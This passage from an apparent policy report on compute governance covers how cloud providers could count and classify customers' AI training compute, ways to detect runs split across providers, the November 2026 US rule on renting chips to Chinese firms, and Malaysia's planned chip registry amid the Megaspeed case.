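If the customer spent all this compute on one model, the missing hours would determine whether the model crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider would have to find out whether the machines were idle during those hours or running a job that wasn't logged.

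This comparison catches gaps in the logs, but both sets of figures come from the provider, which could hide a customer's work by leaving it out of both. Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's effectiveness as "medium" because it provides meaningful assurance but a sophisticated company could evade it. An auditor would learn more by comparing the provider's total with a figure from someone else, such as the customer's declaration or the electricity company's meter readings.

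Twice-yearly reports would also arrive too late to stop a training run. Beam's main training stage took 22 days, so a similar run in January might first appear in a report in July. Egan and Heim's scheme would give earlier warning. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the scheme would have providers track each customer's chip-hours and set off alerts at fixed fractions of the regulatory threshold.

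The audit is fairly invasive, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting it to heavy users in high-risk countries. They would also leave much of the checking to private auditors, because the bureau has a small budget and outdated technology. But the government would first have to create a system for accrediting the auditors, since none exists.

A customer's total compute also includes work other than training. Running a finished model to answer users' requests, known as inference, takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token. A company that used a 200-billion-parameter model to process 25 trillion tokens would use 10^25 FLOP without training anything. The total gives the regulator an upper limit on the size of any training run, but the provider needs other evidence to show whether the customer trained a model.

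### Telling training from other work

A provider can often recognise training without reading the customer's code or data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to use tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network. The chips would stay fairly evenly busy for a long time, whereas inference tends to rise and fall with demand. The machines would exchange data with each other in regular patterns but have little traffic with the internet.

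During training, power draw also dips briefly each time the chips update the model's parameters, which they do regularly in training but not during inference. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chips do less arithmetic and use less power.

Providers already collect much of this information to maintain their machines. They get less of it from "bare metal" rentals, where the customer installs all the software, because they can't easily read the chips' internal counters. They can still measure power and network traffic from outside.

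Ansari's survey reports that software has identified AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, and rates the method as ready to use in clouds where customers cooperate. The figure comes, via Heim and colleagues, from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, in which Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) trained software to identify which kind of neural network a chip was running. Every job in their data was already AI, so the experiment did not test whether software can distinguish AI training from other work.

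The data came from a supercomputing centre at MIT, where researchers ran 3,430 jobs themselves and labelled each one (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*). The jobs covered ten families of neural network in 26 versions, and most of them processed images. Weiss and colleagues used seven readings from each chip, including its temperature, its power draw and how busy it was. Their best models identified the right network at least 95 per cent of the time.

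The data contained no weather simulations, video rendering or chatbots answering users, so the experiment can't show how often the software would mistake these for training. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because many jobs used several chips and Weiss and colleagues seem to have divided the data by chip instead of by job. The software could therefore have learned from one chip's data and then been tested on data from another chip in the same job.

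Today's workloads can be much larger. The MIT machines had 448 Nvidia V100 chips in total, while Beam's main stage alone used 6,144 much newer ones. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that real customers also use a wider variety of software and hardware than the researchers did. They warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

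Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their software took nine readings from each chip every second and distinguished training from the other jobs with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When trained on one model of data-centre chip and tested on another, it was still more than 90 per cent accurate.

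A provider could still raise many false alarms, because most jobs are not training runs. The software correctly flagged 98.9 per cent of training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs were training runs, the software would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about 30, so the provider would have to investigate before reporting anyone. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare large jobs in advance and following up where the software's classification is uncertain.

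Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power drawn by a single H200 chip with a probe clamped around its supply cable. From five-second recordings, their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. An external probe is most useful when the owner of the machines is under suspicion, because the owner's software could report false readings. But an inspector would need access to the building to install it.

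Both teams also tested jobs they had deliberately disguised. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had tested this systematically, so these results fill a gap. Rahman and Tajdari's software caught an average of 92 per cent of disguised training when it had not seen that type of disguise before, but only 43 per cent in the hardest case. Gargiulo and Kulp's software caught at least 98 per cent after they added a rule for the hardest type. Disguise slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent in their tests. That would add millions of dollars to the cost of a large run, although a government with a secret project might accept it.

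These results come from small machines. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) covers a whole data centre's power draw, but its tests use simulated data because the researchers had no real measurements. Rahman and Tajdari also list no reinforcement learning among their training jobs. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as inference, so this stage may be harder to recognise as training. Beam used more than twice as much chip time for reinforcement learning as for its main stage.

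### When several providers each see part of a run

Even perfect accounts at one provider can miss a large run. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and divides the work equally among four providers:

2 × 10^25 ÷ 4 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP each

The model's training compute is twice the European threshold, but each provider supplied only half the threshold. Each would see a customer renting about 5,000 H100s for a month, a large order but not an extraordinary one. The developer would still have to notify the European Commission, because the threshold applies to the model. If the developer didn't, no provider could tell from its own records that a notification was missing.

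Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-chosen threshold makes splitting a run across providers impractical. If the threshold is just above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few companies can supply compute on that scale. The argument works well for the very largest models, since a run the size of Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would need at least 50 providers to keep each share within 10^25 FLOP. The argument works poorly for models just above the threshold, such as the one in the example.

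A regulator could deal with these smaller cases by making providers report well below the legal threshold. If providers had to report any customer that used more than 10^24 FLOP, all four in the example would file a report, and the regulator could add up the totals. But providers would also have to report many more customers that aren't training large models.

Heim and colleagues also propose that providers record the speed of the computing available to each customer, as well as the total amount used. A customer that rents a very large cluster for a few days may have a modest total, but the cluster's size would suggest that the rental was part of a larger project.

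### Sharing customer records

Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform where cloud providers would share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. They cite Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Splitting a training run resembles "structuring", in which a criminal breaks up a large payment to stay below the amount that banks must report.

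The comparison is imperfect because banks share information under Section 314(b) when they already suspect something. In the four-provider example, no provider has reason to be suspicious until someone adds up the totals, so cloud providers would need to share records of large customers routinely.

The providers would also need to recognise when their accounts belong to the same customer, which might use a parent company's name with one provider, a subsidiary's with another and a research partnership's with a third. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed identity checks for chip buyers would collect the information needed to link these accounts: the company's registration number, parent and subsidiary companies, main shareholders and directors. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on risky customers, which can include commissioning an investigation into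 who really owns a company. Doing this for every customer would be expensive, but it would be manageable for the few that rent thousands of chips.

Even good ownership data won't reveal every connection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that screening software can miss owners who hide behind complicated company structures, and Heim and colleagues expect AI to make forged identity documents more convincing.

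Competition law is another obstacle. Cloud companies compete for the same customers, so exchanging details of what each customer buys could look like an attempt to fix prices or divide the market. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share under antitrust law. Heim and colleagues would limit the risk with technical methods that let providers combine figures without showing each other the underlying records.

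A simpler solution would be to send the records only to the government. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, the bureau could receive every provider's report anyway, so it could match customers and add up the totals itself. It would need a common customer number and a consistent way of estimating utilisation. If one provider used a measured utilisation of 18 per cent and another used a default of 40 per cent, the total would be hard to interpret.

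The government would still miss providers in countries that don't take part. Privacy law could also prevent foreign records from reaching it. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. They suggest that providers could report European customers to their own governments, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

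### How realistic splitting is

Developers do spread large training runs over several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on chips in more than one of its data centres, according to its 2025 technical report. This matters little for compute accounting, because Google has the records for all its own sites. Heim and colleagues think a single provider can fairly easily add up a run's compute across its data centres.

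Splitting a run between rival companies is harder. In the main training stage, chips usually exchange updates constantly, so slow connections between sites would hold up the whole run. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because separate groups of machines can work on different attempts and send back the results. In 2026, Beam's main stage ran on a single cluster, while a later stage used practice environments in two clouds. Neither Beam's nor Gemini 2.5's main training stage was split between competing providers. Dividing the later stages seems much more realistic, and they now account for a large share of the compute.

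OpenAI and Anthropic both rent compute from several cloud providers, so each provider's count of their compute is incomplete. A regulator would need to combine the providers' counts to get accurate totals, even for developers that hide nothing.

Detecting a split run also depends on classifying the work at each site. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 paper in which Seferis and Fist argue that such runs are detectable if every provider can reliably recognise training on its own machines. According to Ansari, accuracy falls when developers distribute training across providers, which is when a regulator would most need the method.

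### Commercial limits

Chip-hours are sensitive even when no code or data is shared with them. A sudden increase can show that a developer has started training a new model and roughly how large it will be. Some cloud companies also develop competing models or have invested in a customer's rivals. OpenAI, for example, would have good reason to object if its other providers had to share its records with Google.

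Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could keep the detailed records and report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect most customers' information, but it would leave the regulator without the totals it needs to find a run split between several providers.

Resellers create a different gap. If a company rents 10,000 chips and sublets them to 20 customers, the provider's bill shows one very large customer that may not train anything itself. The reseller would have to keep its own accounts and pass them on, as the lapsed American cloud proposal would have required. The regulator would then have to avoid counting the same chip-hours in both the provider's report and the reseller's.

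The most serious gap is compute that developers own, as at Google and Meta, because the company that reports the compute also benefits from underreporting it. Egan and Heim said the government might extend their scheme to such companies, but letting a company check itself verifies little. Heim and colleagues see a similar conflict of interest where a cloud provider has a large financial stake in a developer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI and Amazon has in Anthropic.

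They suggest protecting whistleblowers, sending in government inspectors, and licensing large providers as some countries license water companies. A provider that submitted false accounts could then lose its licence or its access to new chips. Inspectors could also use external power probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's, although nobody has yet shown that these work across a building with tens of thousands of chips.

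### The constitutional objection

Cloud customers can encrypt their files and use "confidential computing", which processes data in a protected part of the hardware that even the provider can't read. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a US law requiring providers to inspect this data could be unconstitutional.

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Lu argues that if a provider inspected a customer's training data only because the law required it, a court might treat the provider as the government's agent and apply the same limits to it. Encryption would strengthen the customer's case, since it shows that the customer expected privacy and took steps to protect it. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak. American courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and Lu argues that forcing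 a provider to write software to break its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional.

These objections are weaker for billing records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the phone numbers a person had dialled, because the phone company already recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to apply the same reasoning to usage logs and the amount of compute a customer bought. The government can also require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome. A report that a customer used 7.2 million chip-hours would probably qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether the customer's model could help hackers might not.

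This supports a system based on billing records, which are enough to calculate a customer's compute. Congress might still have to change the Stored Communications Act, because it can protect customer records even where the Constitution doesn't. The Center for Democracy and Technology cited that law against the 2024 cloud proposal.

A provider cannot use bills alone to apply rules that depend on the training data, such as the cancelled order's lower threshold for biological models. It would have to trust the developer, inspect the data, or use a technical method that proves what the data was without revealing it.

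Detailed power recordings are also harder to defend than bills. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and even its parameters. Most of the readings that providers already collect are taken once a second, which should reveal much less, and providers have their own business reasons to collect them. A provider would have no such reason to install a high-speed probe, so if the government ordered one, a court might be more likely to treat it as a government search.

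## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

On 19 November 2026, the United States began to restrict how much advanced computing power foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies. A supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that these companies will be able to use more than a set amount of the data centre's capacity. Cloud providers outside the United States therefore have to count how much computing power their Chinese customers can use, a practice that researchers had previously only proposed.

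The rule targets the gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023. Data centres in Southeast Asia had been meeting much of the Chinese demand for rented chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing* reports that in July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres.

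### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it. The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies when a data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group.

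The rule restricts a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The bureau decides licence applications case by case.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to restricted companies, the bureau treats the change of use as a "transfer", even though the chips don't move, and the data centre itself needs a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this applies even to a company that had no part in importing the chips.

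The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24. The bureau's lapsed 2024 cloud proposal would have required identity checks on such a customer. American cloud companies must follow the new rule at their data centres abroad.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips and training compute

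An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is that speed, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers, according to the National Law Review:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
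| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Beam's main training stage used 6,144 chips of the B300 generation, about 28 times the limit. The cancelled Executive Order 14110 required owners to report a cluster only if it was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s or more, and it did not require a licence.

TPP is an imperfect measure of training speed. Reflection AI gave the peak speed of Beam's chips as 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which would make their TPP 36,000 if that speed is for 16-bit numbers. The higher official-style figure of 54,000 is probably based on the chip's speed with much shorter numbers. A customer training in 16-bit numbers would then get about a third less computing speed from 223 B300s than from 758 H100s, although both groups have the same aggregate TPP.

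At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s do this much work in a day:

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 2.59 × 10^22 FLOP

At that rate they would take about 386 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for models with systemic risk. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 53 years.

The American limit applies to how fast the available chips could work, while the European threshold applies to the total computation they perform, so a rental can exceed one without exceeding the other. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for two years could use about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP without its provider needing a licence. If it rented 7,580 H100s for a single day, the provider would need a licence, although the company would use only about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

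A capacity limit is much easier to apply in advance, because the supplier can work out a data centre's TPP from a list of chips without knowing how heavily a customer will use them or for how long. It also rules out the fast, very large runs that need thousands of chips at once. But it doesn't stop a developer from training a smaller model over many months, and checking the limit doesn't show officials how much compute went into any model.

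A developer could also split its rentals among unconnected providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten, every provider would be below the limit, but the 7,000 chips together could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 42 days. Like other split runs, this would suit reinforcement learning or many separate experiments better than a main training stage.

### Checking the customer's customers

A supplier has "knowledge" under the export regulations if it is aware of a high probability that a data centre will exceed the limit. To show that it lacked this knowledge, the supplier must obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give them to the bureau. Those checks must establish whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

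If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead with the sale. The data centre has a good reason to reply, because failing to answer can hold up a delivery of chips it wants. Under the European AI Act, by contrast, a missing notification can go unnoticed.

The presumption does little against false answers. A customer with forged ownership papers could pass the data centre's checks, and the supplier would receive a complete and convincing file. The supplier also earns money from the sale, so it has little reason to look for problems the bureau wouldn't blame it for missing.

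The checks also cover companies that don't rent chips themselves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's preamble on customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a restricted company, take part in such training, or provide models to such a company. Suppose a Japanese developer rents 1,000 H100s and sells access to its translation model to a Chinese online shop. The data centre might need a licence because the developer provides a model to a Chinese company. It isn't clear whether all 1,000 chips would count towards the limit or only those used to serve the shop.

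A data centre can't answer this question from its bills, which show how many chips the developer rented but not who uses its models. The data centre would have to ask the developer, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect some companies to rewrite their contracts so that they can ask. This goes further than the audit of logs and bills that Avellar and Grunewald proposed.

Law firms also differ on which owners matter. The licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but the required checks also cover who controls the company. Holland & Knight take this as a sign that the bureau reads "ultimate parent" broadly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes companies owned or controlled from a restricted country as restricted. A Singapore start-up with a powerful Chinese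 investor could therefore be restricted under one reading but not another.

Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient that renting above the limit to restricted companies would require one. A data centre operator that later takes on restricted customers therefore can't easily claim it didn't know a licence was needed.

### Adding up customers and sites

Suppose a provider has two data centres in Japan and rents chips to two customers, one of which rents chips at both sites. Customer A is a subsidiary of a Chinese company. Customer B is a Singaporean firm that trains models for a different Chinese company.

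| Customer | Site | Chips | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 300 H100s | 4.75 million |
| A | Second | 100 B200s | 3.60 million |
| B | Second | 80 B300s | 4.32 million |
| Total | | | 12.67 million |

The provider needs a licence only if it has to add together the TPP for both customers at both sites. Customer A has access to 8.35 million TPP across the two sites. Without customer A's chips at the first site, the total at the second is only 7.92 million TPP.

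According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it is unclear whether the rule's limit applies to each customer separately or to all of them combined. The bureau's preamble refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes counting what restricted companies, in the plural, receive at one data centre or across linked ones. A cautious provider would count these customers together. If the limit applied to each customer separately, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 750 H100s at the same site.

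The sites belong in one total if they are "linked data centers", meaning sites whose physical or digital network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A large cloud company may move work between its data centres all the time, so its sites in several countries could count as one. Two sites that copy each other's backups but run separate jobs may be harder to classify.

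Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that providers consider separating the computing power they offer to restricted companies from the rest. This would make the count easier to defend, because a fixed group of chips would serve only those customers. It would also be less efficient, because the provider couldn't use idle chips in one group to serve customers of the other.

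The definition of aggregate TPP adds up the speeds of the chips in a group without accounting for hours of use, which leaves it unclear how to count chips under a cloud contract. If a customer may use any of 5,000 chips but normally uses 500, counting the chips it may use gives a total ten times as high as counting those it does use. The word "access" favours the higher total, which a provider would have to calculate from its contracts and software settings instead of its bills.

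### The 90-day deadline

A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then isn't enough. A provider therefore also depends on how quickly the bureau processes its application.

The rule doesn't define a significant volume. WilmerHale thinks the bureau probably means the 12 million TPP limit, and Jones Day treats a significant volume and that limit as the same. That is the most natural reading, but a provider renting 700 H100s to a Chinese company, which is below the limit, can't be certain it can ignore the deadline.

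Data centres that keep operating without a licence face "future export restrictions". This threat matters most to providers that want to expand, because they need more American chips. The bureau can also put evaders on the Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. According to the preamble, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

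### The records the government receives

Under the rule, suppliers and data centres keep most of the records, and there is no central register of cloud customers. The bureau sees the records when it asks for them or when someone applies for a licence. Two exclusions require companies to send information without being asked.

The first concerns shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will end up with prohibited users. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to these countries whoever will use them. There is an exclusion for recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, but only if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what each report must contain:

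- the companies in the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the number of items and the date

Officials could use these reports to catalogue the chips that American companies install in the five countries, and compare the total with the chips at a site. But the reports describe transactions, so they won't show whether a chip is still there a year later. To check that, the government would need evidence from the country itself, such as the data on chip imports and electricity use that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose.

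The second exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. A data centre can provide computing power for these systems without a licence if the exporter files a report with the bureau. The customer must use the system only for this purpose. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exclusion doesn't cover systems that include generative models.

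A Chinese social media company could in principle rent 20,000 H100s under this exclusion and train a language model on them instead of a recommender. To catch this, the provider would have to recognise what kind of model the customer was training. Rahman and Tajdari's software wouldn't help, because it would detect training in either case. Software like that of Weiss and colleagues, which identified the type of neural network, would be more relevant, but they tested it on much smaller machines.

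The rule doesn't appear to require anyone to declare a training dataset. The closest it comes is its definition of a recommender system, which covers only systems that base their suggestions on users' behaviour, past transactions or features of the items on offer. The exporter doesn't have to list any datasets in the monthly reports or the customer checks, and the monthly reports don't have to include training compute.

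### The worldwide rule it replaced

The November rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. That rule would have required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and a cap on chips for many other countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that some large cloud companies could have built data centres abroad under a single authorisation if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. To prove this, they would have needed an inventory of their chips by location.

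The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the government never did. The repeal removes the rule's country caps and its controls on the weights of advanced models. For most allied countries, the government now focuses less on where the chips go and more on who rents them.

The earlier rule also had a low-volume exception of 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year, equal to about 1,700 H100s. This is more than twice the new limit, but it applied to shipments, so a data centre could have received a new allowance every year. The new limit applies to the capacity available to restricted companies, whenever the data centre bought the chips.

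### Whether renting was already illegal

The bureau had told companies in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The bureau reasoned that the provider sends the customer no chip, software or technology, and the machine stays where it is.

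The bureau now says some of these rentals have needed a licence since October 2023. An export control from that date covers chips sent abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. In the new rule's preamble, the bureau says this includes chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

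The older test and the new one can therefore catch different data centres:

| Data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 50% of compute? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 300 H100s | Yes, 75% | No, 4.7 million |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | No, 10% | Yes, 15.8 million |

A small provider may have more to fear from the bureau's reading of the 2023 control than from the new limit. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past rentals "contestable". The National Law Review article mocks the idea that a ban existed for three years without companies noticing. The bureau's main support is the phrase "for an entity", which is broad enough to cover more than deliveries to a Chinese address. But a company that rented out chips in 2024 could point to two official statements that seemed to allow it.

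WilmerHale doubt whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control foreign access to chips through cloud services, and WilmerHale infer that the bureau thought it needed a new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026), but the Senate hasn't approved it.

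The bureau probably has a stronger case for new shipments, since export controls already restrict chips according to who will use them and how. Its case is weaker for chips already installed, because it has to describe a new rental contract as a transfer even though the machines stay with the same provider. The bill would remove much of the doubt about future rentals if Congress passed it, but companies could still argue over what the 2023 control meant.

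### How chip sellers have responded

Nvidia had begun to limit its customers' Chinese business before the rule came out. On 3 November, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was telling data centre partners to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese firms. According to UA.News, Nvidia gave this advice verbally, and it applied to future contracts. The company had also sent buyers notices about the legal risks of the Remote Access Security Act.

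The cap would keep a data centre just below the 50 per cent test that the bureau later set out, but it allows far more than the new limit. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, with a combined TPP about 65 times the 12 million threshold. A percentage cap is also easy for a growing provider to meet, because each new customer from elsewhere lets it take on more Chinese ones.

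After the rule, CNBC reported that some sellers had told neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, to drop all Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying Nvidia's processors (Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, describes the report). The law doesn't require this. A provider that rents 100 H100s to a Chinese company, for example, supplies only 1.6 million TPP. But a complete ban means the seller doesn't have to work out which sites are linked and which customers to add together, or risk the bureau later disagreeing with its answer.

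If sellers won't supply any provider with Chinese customers, those customers also have a stronger reason to hide who they are. Under the 12 million TPP limit, a small Chinese company can rent openly, and the provider can record the rental. If the company can't rent openly, it may look for a middleman, and its use of the chips would be recorded under someone else's name.

Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* cites a Financial Times report that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia wouldn't let their orders ship for now. Sellers were looking for new buyers for thousands of B300 chips meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and the price of renting a B300 had fallen by about 7 per cent in a month. That month seems to have begun before the rule took effect, so the rule may explain only part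 of the fall. Nvidia was also under scrutiny over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, which may have made it more cautious than the rule alone would have.

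## Malaysia and Megaspeed: registering chips and checking that they are there

Malaysia plans to make data centres tell the government how many AI chips they import, how much electricity they use, who runs them and where they are. The government wants to stop companies from importing restricted American chips and shipping them on to China. Officials can check a register of chips by going to look for them, which they can't do with a declared amount of training compute. But a chip can be where the register lists it and still be training a model for a company that the United States wants to keep from using such chips.

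### How the plan came about

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Singapore had charged three men in a $390 million fraud case over servers that may have reached China through Malaysia. Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny on alleged Nvidia chip* (2025) reports that investigators had found no evidence that the chips had arrived at the Malaysian data centre named as their destination.

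Malaysia had few rules of its own to enforce. In June 2025 the trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). The following month it introduced requirements for anyone exporting powerful American AI chips or moving them through the country. These requirements apply when chips leave, so they did not give officials a list of the chips imported for use in Malaysia. Without such a list, officials are unlikely to notice when a smuggler ships chips out undeclared.

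The current minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the disclosure plan on 12 November 2026. According to *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*, he said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and re-exported them without using them there.

Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, 55 of which are operating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. An inspection team could visit all 55 in a year by going to about one a week. But the minister has not said whether officials would inspect the sites or whether operators would have to report each chip's model and serial number.

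The timing of the disclosure law is also uncertain. The Digital Ministry expects to bring a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to parliament in 2027, but *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports* describes the disclosure law as separate from that bill. The government doesn't appear to have announced a penalty for false disclosures.

Johari later narrowed the plan. Operators will have to declare only chips that are subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). This reduces paperwork, but the register won't show the country's total computing power. Its coverage will also change whenever the United States changes its list of controlled chips.

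### Who imports the chips

On 1 December 2026, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of buyers so that officials could create records for them and monitor whether the equipment left Malaysia, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

Data centre operators could not easily supply the list. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, told The Star newspaper that operators had never had to disclose their customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. A law could override those agreements, but colocation operators may still not know who uses their tenants' machines.

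Johari's plan puts the duty on operators and the largest cloud companies. If a tenant imports its own servers, the operator would have to ask the tenant how many chips they contain, and a tenant planning to smuggle them has a reason to lie. A duty on the importer, enforced at customs, would be harder to avoid.

The United States has some of the information Malaysia wants. Avellar and Grunewald note that US licence applications and export filings name end users and quantities. The monthly reports that the November rule requires for some shipments to Malaysia will add detail. These records would give Malaysia a starting list, but resellers may since have passed the chips on.

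Tan also wants a confidential way to report, so that the authorities can identify sites without exposing commercial information. The Straits Times describes the planned records as part of a "public registry". If competitors could read these records, they could work out how fast a rival was expanding, so operators would have a reason to disclose as little as possible.

### What US and Malaysian officials know about Megaspeed

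Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed* attributes the purchase figure to Bloomberg's review of trade records. Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed broke export controls by diverting chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

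On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Officials will normally refuse licences to supply them. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Alibaba, whose Singapore unit Apex Enterprise Solutions is on the list, called that listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

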